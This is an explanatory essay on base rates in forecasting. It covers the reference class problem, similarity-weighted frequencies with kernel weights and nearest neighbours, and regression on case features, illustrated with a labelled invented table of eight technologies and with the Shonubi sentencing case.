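# Similarity-weighted base rates and regression on case features as alternatives to fixed reference classes

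## What goes wrong when a forecast rests on one class of past cases?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred among past cases. Doctors use base rates to estimate whether a patient will survive the year, and planners use them to estimate what a railway will cost. Forecasters usually get a base rate by choosing a reference class, which is a fixed set of past cases, and counting how many had the outcome. They give every case in the class equal weight and ignore all others. If the outcome occurred in 30 of the 100 cases in the class, the forecast for the new case, or target case, starts at 30 per cent.

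Forecasting from one class of past cases works well when everyone agrees which cases belong in it. People often disagree, and two careful forecasters with the same historical record can then report very different numbers. Weighting past cases by their similarity to the target and regressing outcomes on case features are both responses to that disagreement.

An outside view is a forecast made from the record of comparable past cases, while an inside view starts from the particulars of the case and a model of how it works. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called these the "external" and "internal" approaches in *Intuitive Prediction*. In their example of a new novel, what an editor knows about the author, style and plot is singular information, and what the editor knows about the sales of novels in general is distributional information. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information,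 even when it is scanty and unreliable, and that this neglect of the distribution is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story of a team, including Kahneman, that set out to write a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had all needed between seven and ten years. The team finished eight years later.

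Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, helped turn the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. The case for this method in transport planning is strong. In Flyvbjerg's data, which cover 70 years, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 per cent for rail, 33.8 per cent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 per cent for roads, and the forecasts did not improve over time. Adding the average overrun to the engineers' estimates would have made them more accurate on the whole.

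Choosing between those averages takes judgement. A tram that runs along a street resembles a railway and, in some respects, a road scheme, and the allowance for overruns is more than twice as large for one as for the other. Somebody still has to choose the class, so Flyvbjerg seems to go too far when he writes that the outside view bypasses human bias because nobody has to imagine what might go wrong. He says the class should be broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable, and he concedes that the choice gets harder for new and unfamiliar technologies.

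Kahneman and Tversky had described the same trade-off in forecasting a book's sales. Earlier books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new one could easily sell outside their range. All hardcover novels together supply plenty of data, but many have little in common with the new book. They thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise. Sometimes a change of units helps. The costs of development projects in different industries can't sensibly be compared, but their percentage overruns can go into one class.

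### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, and it is older than the psychology. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that any individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The problem is mild when one class contains another, as humanity contains Englishmen, because the forecaster can usually prefer the smaller class if it has enough members. Venn's harder case was a consumptive Englishman thinking of moving to Madeira, in a hypothetical where nine in ten English people suffer from living there and nine in ten consumptives benefit. Both figures may be correct, and Venn noted that an insurance office could stay solvent using either one until the consumptive English discovered which description earned them the lower premium. For the man himself, however, the two figures support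 opposite predictions. Most people would go by his illness rather than his nationality, but that choice draws on medical knowledge that neither figure contains.

Most later writers start from the advice of Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series. Under that definition, a single case has no probability of its own and is assigned the figure for its class. Reichenbach accepted that the choice of class depends on what the forecaster knows. Fetzer (1977), in *Reichenbach, Reference Classes, and Single Case 'Probabilities'*, quotes his rule from a 1949 book, which is to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For a 21-year-old man with tuberculosis, that class is 21-year-olds with tuberculosis, rather than all 21-year-olds or all tuberculosis patients. The forecaster ignores properties that make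 no difference to the frequency, such as the man's initials.

Narrowing a class can make forecasts more accurate. If an outcome occurs in half the cases in a class, a forecaster who knows only that will be right half the time. But if the class splits into two equal parts, with the outcome occurring in 25 per cent of cases in one and 75 per cent in the other, a forecaster who can tell the parts apart and always bets on the likelier result will be right 75 per cent of the time.

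The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that accounts of probability as reasonable belief or as a physical tendency, not just as frequency, also run into versions of this problem, at least if they give any guidance about what to expect. His remedy is to treat every probability as conditional, so that "75 per cent" is short for "75 per cent, given that the case has certain features". Different figures for the same case then no longer contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that the forecaster still has to decide which of them to act on.

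### Why the narrowest class runs out

Reichenbach's rule requires a narrow class and reliable statistics, and there is seldom enough history for both. If each yes-or-no property removes half of the remaining cases, ten properties reduce a thousand past cases to about one. The observed rate also becomes less reliable as the class shrinks. Franklin (2010) explains in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* that reliability improves only with the square root of the number of cases. For an outcome with a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the observed rate) is 5 percentage points with 100 cases and 16 points with ten.

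Fetzer took this narrowing to its limit with the example of his own car, which failed to start one misty morning in March 1976. It was a 1970 Audi with a Kentucky licence plate and 88,358.4 miles on it, parked in the right-hand section of a three-car garage, and its owner had drunk a cup of coffee half an hour before. Enough details like these pick out a single event in history, so the class has one member and a failure rate of 100 per cent. Such a class cannot show which details mattered, though damp in the distributor may well have and Fetzer's flannel overshirt presumably did not. Fetzer counted this against the whole frequency theory of probability. Even a forecaster who does not go that far faces a practical difficulty, because Reichenbach's permission to ignore irrelevant properties is usable only by someone who has already tested them in wider classes or has other grounds for thinking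 them irrelevant.

Courts face the same choice in sentencing. In *United States v. Shonubi*, which Franklin discusses, the sentence depended on how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through New York's Kennedy airport on seven earlier, undetected trips. The estimate came from the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Toll collectors would have been an absurd reference class, but the reason can't be found in the smuggling figures alone. Franklin argues that people have reasonable prior beliefs about what is relevant to the amount smuggled, and that a court should examine those beliefs as it would any other evidence.

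### Two classes and no data on their overlap

Sometimes the narrowest class has no data. Franklin quotes a well-known example that the philosopher S. F. Barker gave in 1957. Jones is a Texan and a philosopher, and we want to know how likely he is to be a millionaire. In the example, 99 per cent of Texans are millionaires, and 1 per cent of philosophers are. Under Reichenbach's rule, we would use the figure for Texan philosophers, but nobody has one. Franklin calls the problem unsolved and expects that in practice people will argue about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth.

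According to Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, the common view is that no inference is possible here until somebody collects data on the overlap. Thorn disagrees and offers a formula. Form every pair of one Texan and one philosopher. Keep only the pairs in which both people are millionaires or neither is, and find the share of these in which both are. Jones paired with himself belongs among the pairs that remain, since he cannot both be a millionaire and not be one, so that share can serve as his probability. If the two rates are r₁ and r₂, it equals

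r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)].

For Jones the result is 50 per cent.

Despite its appealing symmetry, the formula leaves out how common millionaires are in general, which can matter a great deal. If 1 per cent of all people are millionaires, philosophers are typical, and learning that Jones is a philosopher gives little reason to move away from the 99 per cent rate for Texans. If the overall rate is instead 99 per cent, Texans are typical, and the estimate should fall towards the 1 per cent rate for philosophers. Any estimate for Jones needs an assumption about how the two properties combine, which the two rates do not supply.

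### Eight invented technologies

The same problems appear in the record below, which is small enough to check by hand. Its eight past technologies, labeled by letter, are invented. Each has a score for supply concentration, meaning how far a few producers control the supply, and another for military value. Both scores are indices with no maximum. The outcome is whether the technology came under a binding international limit within 20 years.

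| Technology | Supply concentration | Military value | Binding international limit within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | yes |
| B | 8 | 3 | yes |
| C | 7 | 9 | no |
| D | 6 | 2 | yes |
| E | 4 | 7 | no |
| F | 3 | 3 | no |
| G | 2 | 8 | no |
| H | 1 | 2 | no |

The target case, T, is a new technology that scores 6 on concentration and 7 on military value. It belongs to at least four reference classes that a forecaster could defend using.

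| Reference class for T | Members | Cases with a limit | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past technologies | A to H | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Concentration of at least 5 | A, B, C, D | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Military value of at least 5 | A, C, E, G | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Both scores at least 5 | A, C | 1 of 2 | 50% |

Someone who thinks that limits succeed when there are few producers to police will report 75 per cent, and someone who thinks that states refuse to give up useful weapons will report 25 per cent, though both have counted correctly.

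Reichenbach's rule would favour the last row if its statistics were reliable, but they are not. With one limit in two cases, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 to about 99 per cent. Thorn's formula also turns the rates of 75 and 25 per cent into 50 per cent, but the two input rates rest on four cases each, so they are nearly as unreliable.

More past cases would solve part of this problem. If each letter stood for a thousand technologies with the same scores and outcomes, the percentages would stay the same, but the class in the last row would have 2,000 members. Its 50 per cent would then be reliable, though adding a third feature could still change it. An insurer can often wait for more policyholders of the right sort, but major technologies arrive too slowly for forecasters to do the same.

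Extra cases would help less in deciding where the border belongs. Nothing in the table marks 5 as the point at which supply becomes concentrated. Moving the border to 6 leaves the high group unchanged, but moving it to 7 puts T in the low group with D, E, F, G and H. Only D among those five came under a limit, so the base rate for T drops from 75 per cent to 20 per cent, even though no scores have changed. The new grouping also gives H, with a concentration of 1, the same weight as D, which has exactly T's concentration, and leaves out C, which is only one point away from T.

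A forecaster can use the past cases without drawing a boundary around a class in two ways. One is to weight each case by its similarity to T, so that C and E, which are close to T on both scores, count for a lot, H counts for very little, and the weight falls gradually in between. The other is to model the outcome as a function of the features, usually by regression. The forecaster estimates from all eight cases how the chance of a limit changes with concentration and with military value, then calculates the chance for a technology that scores 6 and 7.

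## How does weighting past cases by similarity produce a base rate?

A similarity-weighted base rate is an average of past outcomes in which the cases most like the target count for most. To calculate one, write yᵢ = 1 if the outcome occurred in past case i and yᵢ = 0 if it did not, and let sᵢ be the weight that the similarity function gives that case. The forecast is

(s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ),

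which is the total weight of the cases where the outcome occurred, divided by the total weight of all the cases.

*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) introduces the formula with a physician who must give a new patient a prognosis. The physician knows the treatment's overall success rate, but past patients differed in age, heart condition and other ways that may matter. Counting only exact matches may leave very few patients, or none. The formula lets the physician use every patient on file and give more weight to the relevant ones.

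Both of the physician's simpler options are special cases of the formula. If every past case gets the same weight, the forecast is the overall base rate, which for the eight invented technologies is 3 in 8, or 37.5 per cent. If exact matches get a weight of 1 and all other cases get 0, the forecast is the rate in the narrowest possible class. None of the eight technologies has exactly T's scores, so the weights would sum to 0 and the formula would give no forecast. The reference classes in between also fit the formula, because a class is equivalent to a similarity function that gives members a weight of 1 and all other cases 0. For example, the class with both scores at least 5 gives a weight of 1 to A and C.

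Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* that even a simple count, which some people may feel is more objective than a weighted one, depends on a judgement of similarity. No two tosses of a coin are identical, if only because they happen at different times, and people count them together because they judge the differences unimportant. On this view, counting patients together takes the same kind of judgement and differs only in degree. That seems right, but the degree matters in practice, because almost nobody disputes that two coin tosses are alike, while people often dispute whether two technologies are.

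### Measuring the distance between cases

Most similarity functions start from a distance, usually Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two points in feature space. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two cases on each feature. Technology C differs from T by 1 point on supply concentration and 2 on military value, so its distance is √(1² + 2²) = √5, or about 2.2. Technology E differs from T by 2 points on concentration and has the same military value, so its distance is 2, the smallest of the eight.

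The units of the features affect these distances. Multiplying all the concentration scores by ten would change nothing about the technologies, but T would score 60 and E would score 40, putting them 20 points apart. D, which has the same concentration as T, would still be 5 points away and would become the nearest case. Because D came under a binding limit and E never did, a forecaster who relied on the nearest case would reverse the forecast.

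Turcotte (2025), in *Scaling*, gives the example of pricing a four-room house of 1,500 square feet from two past sales. An eight-room house of 1,520 square feet sold for 520,000, and a four-room house of 1,300 square feet sold for 390,000. On the raw numbers, the eight-room house is much closer to the one being priced, because a difference of four rooms is tiny beside a difference of 200 square feet. After rescaling, the four-room house is closer.

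The standard way to rescale a feature is to subtract its average and divide by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the past cases spread. A difference of 1 then means one standard deviation on every feature. The two scores for the eight technologies have standard deviations of 2.9 and 3.0, so rescaling would change little, and the calculations below use the raw scores.

Rescaling does not deal with features that overlap. If a forecaster scored military value twice under slightly different names, Euclidean distance would count the same difference twice. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who had worked on measuring the resemblance between skulls, developed a distance that corrects for this. The original paper is Mahalanobis (1936), *On the generalized distance in Statistics*. With two features, let z₁ and z₂ be the differences between two cases in standard deviations,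 and let r be the correlation between the features across past cases. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

When the correlation r between the two features is zero, Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance on rescaled features. When r is positive, a case that differs from the target in the same direction on both features counts as closer than one that is higher on one and lower on the other. In the table of eight technologies, r is about 0.26. F scores lower than T on both features, while B scores higher on concentration and lower on military value. B is nearer to T by Euclidean distance, but F is nearer by Mahalanobis distance. Eight cases are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so a forecaster would need some other reason to believe this one before using it to change which cases count as most similar.

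### From distance to weight

The next step is to turn distances into weights. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which follows the bell curve:

weight = exp(−d² / 2h²).

Here d is the distance and h is the bandwidth. The weight is 1 for a past case identical to the target, 0.61 at a distance of one bandwidth, 0.14 at two, and 0.01 at three. The table applies this kernel to target T for three values of h, with the nearest technologies first.

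| Technology | Binding limit | Squared distance from T | Weight, h = 1 | Weight, h = 2 | Weight, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | no | 4 | 0.135 | 0.607 | 0.923 |
| C | no | 5 | 0.082 | 0.535 | 0.905 |
| A | yes | 10 | 0.007 | 0.287 | 0.819 |
| G | no | 17 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.712 |
| B | yes | 20 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 0.670 |
| D | yes | 25 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.607 |
| F | no | 25 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.607 |
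| H | no | 50 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.368 |
| **Forecast for T** | | | **3%** | **24%** | **37%** |

At h = 2, the three technologies that came under a limit have a combined weight of 0.413 out of a total of 1.720, which gives a forecast of 24 per cent. At h = 1, E and C together have 97 per cent of the weight, and neither came under a limit. At h = 5, even H has some influence, and the forecast is close to the overall base rate. As h shrinks towards zero, the forecast approaches the outcome of the nearest case, which here is 0 per cent.

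These figures don't require a forecaster to decide which past cases to include, but the choice of bandwidth has much of the same influence. Two forecasters who agree on the scores, the distance metric and the kernel can still report 3 per cent and 37 per cent if they choose different bandwidths. The middle figure, at h = 2, depends heavily on technology A, which supplies more than two-thirds of the weight in favour of a limit. Without A in the record, that forecast would be 9 per cent.

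Choosing a bandwidth involves a trade-off between variance and bias. Shalizi (2019), in *Using Nonparametric Smoothing in Regression*, explains that a narrow bandwidth averages over few cases, so the forecast has high variance because chance affects it more. A wide one introduces bias by including cases that differ from the target and may have had different chances of the outcome. The amount of bias at a given width depends on how quickly the outcome changes with the features. Shalizi draws two curves, adds random noise, and estimates the height of each at one point by averaging the readings within 0.1 of that point. The estimate is 0.71 for the curve with many sharp turns, whose true height is 0.83, and 1 for the gentler curve, whose true height is 0.96.

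The best bandwidth narrows as the number of cases grows, but slowly. With one feature, it is inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about 32 times as many cases. In practice, forecasters often choose the bandwidth by cross-validation, testing how well each candidate would have forecast past cases held out of the calculation.

The exact shape of the kernel usually matters less. Gilboa and other economists often use exp(−d), which falls more gently at long distances than the Gaussian kernel. For T, it gives a forecast of 19 per cent, the same as a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 1.75. Changing the distance metric can have a small or very large effect. Mahalanobis distance, with a bandwidth of two-thirds of a standard deviation (about 2 points on the raw scores), gives 22 per cent instead of 24. Multiplying the concentration scores by ten, with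 a bandwidth of 2, gives D nearly all the weight and raises the forecast above 99.9 per cent.

A forecaster can also set a separate bandwidth for each feature by using one kernel per feature and multiplying the weights together. A very wide bandwidth on a feature makes differences in that feature irrelevant. Someone who thinks only concentration matters, and uses a bandwidth of 2 for it, would forecast 49 per cent for T. Someone who thinks only military value matters would forecast 28 per cent. If the same two people had instead drawn the border of a reference class at 5, they would have forecast 75 and 25 per cent, so the gradual weights reduce the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 21.

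### Nearest neighbours

A simpler method is to pick a number k, find the k past cases nearest to the target and give them equal weight. For T, the three nearest neighbours are E, C and A. One of them came under a limit, so the forecast is 33 per cent. The result can jump as k changes: it is 0 per cent with two neighbours, 25 per cent with four and 40 per cent with five. The k nearest neighbours are in effect a reference class centred on the target and widened until it has k members. The furthest member still gets as much weight as the nearest, and the next case beyond it gets none.

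The method goes back at least to Fix and Hodges (1951), in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. Fix and Hodges wanted to decide which of two populations a new observation came from, without assuming that either followed a bell curve or any other known shape. They proposed expanding a region around the observation until it held k cases from the two samples together, then comparing how many came from each. They had first considered a region of fixed size, but it might hold too few cases if it was small or include cases unlike the observation if it was large. They proved that as the samples grow, the method's decisions approach those of someone who knows both populations exactly, provided that k also grows but shrinks toward zero as a share of all the cases.

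Kernel weighting came a little later. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, developed it independently, according to the historical notes in *Regression Basics*, an earlier chapter of Shalizi's textbook. Statisticians therefore had the similarity formula about forty years before Billot and colleagues wrote about it. The economists contributed an argument for using it as a definition of probability.

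### How many cases the forecast rests on

All eight technologies have a positive weight at h = 1, but it would be misleading to say that the forecast rests on eight cases. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. The documentation for the statistical software package WeightIt, *Compute effective sample size of weighted sample*, gives the usual formula:

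effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If the outcomes are independent and equally noisy, with variance σ², a simple average of n of them has variance σ²/n. A weighted average whose weights add up to 1 has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Setting these variances equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For k equally weighted nearest neighbours, it is k.

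For target T, the effective sample size is 2.0 at h = 1, 3.9 at h = 2 and 7.5 at h = 5. The value at h = 2 is nearly double the two cases in the class with both scores at least 5, so weighting draws somewhat more information from the record. But 3.9 cases are still very few. The usual formula for the standard error of a rate gives about 22 percentage points for the forecast of 24 per cent, and even that is a rough guide with so few cases.

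A large effective sample size does not guarantee a good forecast. The largest of the three comes from the widest bandwidth, which includes technologies that have little in common with T. Effective sample size also reflects only the precision lost to unequal weights. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed an equivalent measure in 1965. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, an article in a Statistics Canada journal, warns that this measure is informative only under special circumstances and adds that clustered samples usually lose precision for a separate reason. Technologies from the same industry and decade could easily form such a cluster, and the true effective sample size would then be lower than the formula suggests.

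### An argument from pooled records

Billot and colleagues justify the weighted average with two axioms about how a forecaster's beliefs should depend on the record of past cases.

The first axiom, invariance, is that the order of the cases makes no difference. If recent cases deserve more weight than old ones, the forecaster can include the date as a feature, and the order of the list then adds no information.

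The second axiom, concatenation, concerns two separate records. If D and E are the records and p(D) and p(E) are the forecasts they support, the forecast from the combined record must be

λp(D) + (1 − λ)p(E), for some λ between 0 and 1.

The forecast from two combined sets of cases must lie between the forecasts from each set alone, and if those agree it must equal them. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler defend this condition with the example of Mary, who is considering an operation. Her doctor says it is more likely to succeed than to fail. A second doctor, who reasons in the same way but has worked for years in a different hospital, says the same. Most people in Mary's position would be reassured and would not ask the doctors to pool their files to check whether the combined evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

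The theorem applies when there are at least three possible outcomes and the forecasts from different records do not all lie on one line. A forecaster then satisfies both axioms if and only if the forecast from any record is a weighted average of the forecasts that each past case would support on its own. Each case's positive weight and single-case forecast stay the same however many other cases are in the record. The weights are unique, except that multiplying all of them by the same positive number makes no difference.

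A small example shows why the axioms are so restrictive. Suppose a doctor has seen three patients: one recovered, one partly recovered and one died. From any one of these cases alone, the doctor would predict the same outcome for a new patient with certainty. From all three together, the doctor gives a new patient a 50 per cent chance of recovery, 30 per cent of partial recovery and 20 per cent of death. By the concatenation axiom, this forecast must be a weighted average of certain death and the doctor's forecast from the other two patients alone. The forecast from those two must therefore be 62.5 per cent for recovery and 37.5 per cent for partial recovery, which keeps the ratio at 5 to 3. Removing the patient who died cannot change the relative weight of the other two.

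The similarity formula follows from this result and two further assumptions. The first is that an outcome absent from the record gets a probability of zero, so a record of one case gives that case's outcome a probability of one. The second is that swapping the names of the outcomes throughout the record swaps their probabilities, so a case's weight cannot depend on its outcome.

Later work filled two gaps in the theorem. In the formula, all patients who recovered support the same single-case forecast. The 2005 paper allowed this but did not address it, and Wang (2019), in a comment on *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extended the theorem to cover it. The theorem also leaves out yes-or-no questions, such as whether a technology came under a limit, because with only two outcomes the second axiom just places one number between two others, which many rules besides a weighted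 average can do. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, derive the same formula from a different set of axioms for estimating a single number.

None of these theorems determines the right weights. In the 2005 result, similarity does not have to decrease with distance, and case A can be more similar to B than B is to A. Billot and colleagues think the similarity function should be estimated from past data.

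### Where pooling goes wrong

The argument depends on the second axiom, which some sensible methods, such as nearest neighbours, violate. Two doctors might each forecast from the three most similar patients on file. If the most similar patient in each file survived and the next two died, both doctors put the chance of survival at one in three. But if they pool their files, the three most similar patients may be the two survivors and one of those who died, and the forecast becomes two in three.

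Billot and colleagues concede that the axiom also fails when a forecaster uses cases to learn about an underlying process and then bases the forecast on that process. Suppose the question is whether the next two tosses of a coin will differ. A record of ten heads suggests they will not, and so does a record of ten tails. Together, the two records suggest that the coin is fair and that the probability is therefore about one half. For a related reason, the formula cannot extrapolate a trend beyond the outcomes already observed.

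They also concede that the formula can be unreasonable when there are very few past cases. With a single past case, it gives that case's outcome a probability of one, however different the new case is. An outcome that has never occurred gets a probability of zero. They consider this acceptable in large databases, and note that people may not think of an outcome that nobody has seen. They intend the formula for databases that have many cases, but too few to match on every combination of features.

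The second axiom causes the trouble with small records. Suppose two doctors have each seen three operations, all successful. Cautious doctors would not call success certain after three cases, and might follow Laplace's rule of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Each would then put the chance of success at 4 in 5. If they pooled their records, the same rule would give 7 in 8. This breaks the axiom because it is higher than either separate forecast, but it is surely reasonable for the doctors to become more confident after seeing more successes. The axiom is much more plausible when both records are long enough for the imaginary cases to make little difference.

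Records of major technologies are seldom that long. If none of the eight technologies had come under a limit, the forecast for T would be 0 per cent at every bandwidth, and few people would accept those odds. A simple count within a reference class has the same weakness, but similarity weighting can make it worse because a narrow bandwidth may leave only two or three cases with much influence.

### Cases that influence each other

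Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler would not use the formula for one kind of question. In their example, an investor named George wants to know the probability of another war in the Middle East within a year. He faces some familiar difficulties, including whether biblical wars belong in the record and whether a case should be a year, a war or a longer period of history. Splitting or merging cases changes how often war appears to break out.

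The more serious difficulty is that earlier wars help to cause or prevent later ones. Governments learn military and political lessons from a war, and they achieve some of their aims but not others. Mary can reasonably assume that other patients' operations do not affect her own, although even that might be wrong if her surgeon had just been sued over the last one. George can't make the same assumption about past wars and the one he is trying to forecast. As Gilboa and colleagues put it, the forecaster is "after a moving target", because each new case changes the probability he is trying to estimate from past cases.

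A war that ended in exhaustion or a lasting settlement may well make the next one less likely, but the formula cannot represent this. Adding a past war to the record can never lower the forecast, because it adds the same weight to the numerator and the denominator. The approach requires past cases to be independent, though not identical. Without that independence, Gilboa and colleagues find neither the axioms nor the formula very plausible.

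The history of technology raises the same problem. If diplomats had copied the limit on technology B from the one on A, the two limits would be closer to one piece of evidence than to two. If a failed attempt to limit C had persuaded governments that such agreements were pointless, the chance of a limit on T would have fallen for a reason largely unrelated to the scores of C and T.

A forecaster could capture some of this history with another feature, such as the number of earlier agreements still in force. That would help if the influence worked the same way each time, but there are rarely enough cases to find out. The lessons people draw from a failed treaty also depend on why it failed. Gilboa and colleagues doubt that an objective probability, meaning one that most reasonable people would accept, can be meaningfully defined for such questions. A forecaster can still calculate a weighted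 rate for them, but has to argue separately that the past cases had little influence on the new one.

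## How does regression on features replace a reference class?

Regression lets a forecaster use every past case without deciding which ones are similar enough to the target to count. But the forecaster has to assume a shape for the relationship between the features and the outcome, the simplest being a straight line.

With two features, a linear regression has the form

forecast = a + b × concentration + c × military value.

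The outcome is still 1 for a binding limit and 0 otherwise. The usual method, least squares, is to choose a, b and c so that the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes add up to as little as possible. For the eight invented technologies, this gives

forecast = 0.031 + 0.155 × concentration − 0.082 × military value.

With the other feature held constant, the chance of a limit is about 15.5 percentage points higher for each extra point of concentration and 8.2 points lower for each extra point of military value. The forecast for T is 39 per cent, close to the overall base rate of 37.5 per cent, because T is above average on both features and the two effects nearly cancel.

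The eight cases give more precise estimates of some slopes than of others. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the military slope runs from about −18 to +1 points, so military value may make no difference. A forecaster who left it out would get 51 per cent for T. A straight line can also give probabilities below 0 or above 100 per cent. This one gives technology B a 103 per cent chance of a limit and G a −32 per cent chance.

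### A reference class is a regression on one yes-or-no feature

Suppose the forecaster replaces the concentration score with a feature that is 1 for technologies scoring at least 5 and 0 for the rest. Least squares then gives

forecast = 0 + 0.75 × (concentration at least 5).

The intercept is the rate of limits outside the class (0), and the intercept plus the slope is the rate inside it (75 per cent). The same holds for any reference class, so counting the cases in a class to get a base rate is already a regression on class membership.

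Adding a second yes-or-no feature, for military value of at least 5, gives

forecast = 0.125 + 0.75 × (concentration at least 5) − 0.25 × (military value at least 5).

The regression gives T 62.5 per cent, but the class of technologies that score at least 5 on both properties has a rate of 50 per cent. They differ because the regression adds the effects of the two properties, while the class rate doesn't depend on any assumption about how they combine. To reproduce the 50 per cent, the forecaster would have to add a third feature, called an interaction, that equals 1 only when both of the others do.

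Adding up effects greatly reduces the data needed. Ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 narrow classes, each with its own rate to estimate, while a regression without interactions needs only 11 numbers and can use every past case to estimate them. It can also give a forecast for a combination that has never occurred, such as Barker's Texan philosopher. But that forecast will be wrong if the effects don't add up, and there are no past cases of the combination that could reveal the error.

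### Choosing a class as choosing a model

Cheng (2009) argues in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* that choosing a reference class and choosing a statistical model are the same problem. He gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will want to compare herself with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, while the defendant will point out that she smokes. A jury would easily reject a class of women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but both sides will propose plausible classes, and intuition is of little help in choosing between those.

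In Cheng's account, a very narrow class is like a curve that wiggles through every point on a graph. Both overfit, meaning that they match chance features of their data and so predict new cases badly. A very broad class instead leaves out information that matters. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng proposes that courts use them to compare the classes the two sides propose. He accepts that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but a court only has to decide which of two proposals is better.

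Cheng's full essay recommends the Akaike information criterion or a similar formula. The criterion is

score = 2p − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of quantities the forecaster estimates from the data and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the outcomes that occurred. Lower scores are better. Each extra quantity adds 2 to the score, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including. The table applies the criterion to several ways of dividing the eight technologies.

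| Division of the record | Rates to estimate | Akaike score | Forecast for T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12.6 | 37.5% |
| Concentration, border at 5 | 2 | 8.5 | 75% |
| Concentration, border at 7 | 2 | 12.8 | 20% |
| Military value, border at 5 | 2 | 14.0 | 25% |
| Both features, borders at 5 | 4 | 10.8 | 50% |

By this test, dividing on concentration at 5 scores better than dividing on military value, so the forecast of 75 per cent is preferred to the forecast of 25 per cent. With so few cases, however, the result could easily change. If technology D had not come under a limit, the border at 7 would have scored best, and the forecast for T would be 0 per cent. The test also does not adjust for how many borders the forecaster tried.

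Cheng's main example is the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, which depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier smuggling trips. On the eighth, in December 1991, customs officers found 427.4 grams in 103 balloons he had swallowed. According to the appeal ruling in *United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, first multiplied this amount by eight and imposed 151 months in prison, in effect using Shonubi alone as the reference class. The appeals court sent the case back and asked for "specific evidence", so Weinstein obtained records of 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the period of the trips. They had carried 432.1 grams on average, so using this larger class would have raised the estimate for the seven trips by only about 33 grams.

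Other classes might have given quite different answers. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, quotes Cheng's list of rival classes, which includes all drug smugglers at the airport and Nigerian smugglers at any airport. The number of trips a smuggler had already made may have mattered more. David Schum, an expert on a court-appointed panel, divided a pound of powdered sugar among 103 balloons, thought about swallowing them, and concluded that smugglers learn to carry more with practice. If so, Shonubi's early loads were probably smaller than the class average. A regression could allow for this by including the trip number as a feature, if the records contained it.

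Weinstein settled on a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and again imposed 151 months. The appeals court rejected this too, because the records showed what 117 other people had done, not what Shonubi had done. No choice of reference class could have met that objection. Shonubi finally received 97 months, according to the last resentencing opinion in *United States v. Shonubi*. Cheng's method can help a court choose between two statistical estimates only if the court is willing to use one.

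### Few parameters or a smooth curve

Franklin replied that Cheng's approach was workable but that a simpler branch of statistics, feature selection, would solve most of the problem. A feature is worth keeping if it correlates with the outcome and adds information that the other features don't supply. The natural reference class is then Reichenbach's narrowest one, defined by the relevant features alone. In the table of eight technologies, concentration has a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome. Military value has a correlation of −0.25, which is easily small enough to be chance. A forecaster who kept only concentration and looked for technologies with exactly T's score would find only D. Regression is more useful here than selection alone because it can still use all eight cases.

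Franklin also doubts that simplicity is the right thing to reward. The Akaike criterion treats a model as simple if it has few parameters, but he points out that a curve shaped like corrugated iron can have as few parameters as a straight line. Other successful methods, including the kernel weighting of the previous section, have no small set of parameters and work by making the forecast change gradually from one point to the next. Franklin suspects that simple models predict well mainly because they tend to be smooth. He finds the preference for few parameters convincing in physics, where people expect simple laws, but less so in economics. The history of technology is surely closer to economics in this respect.

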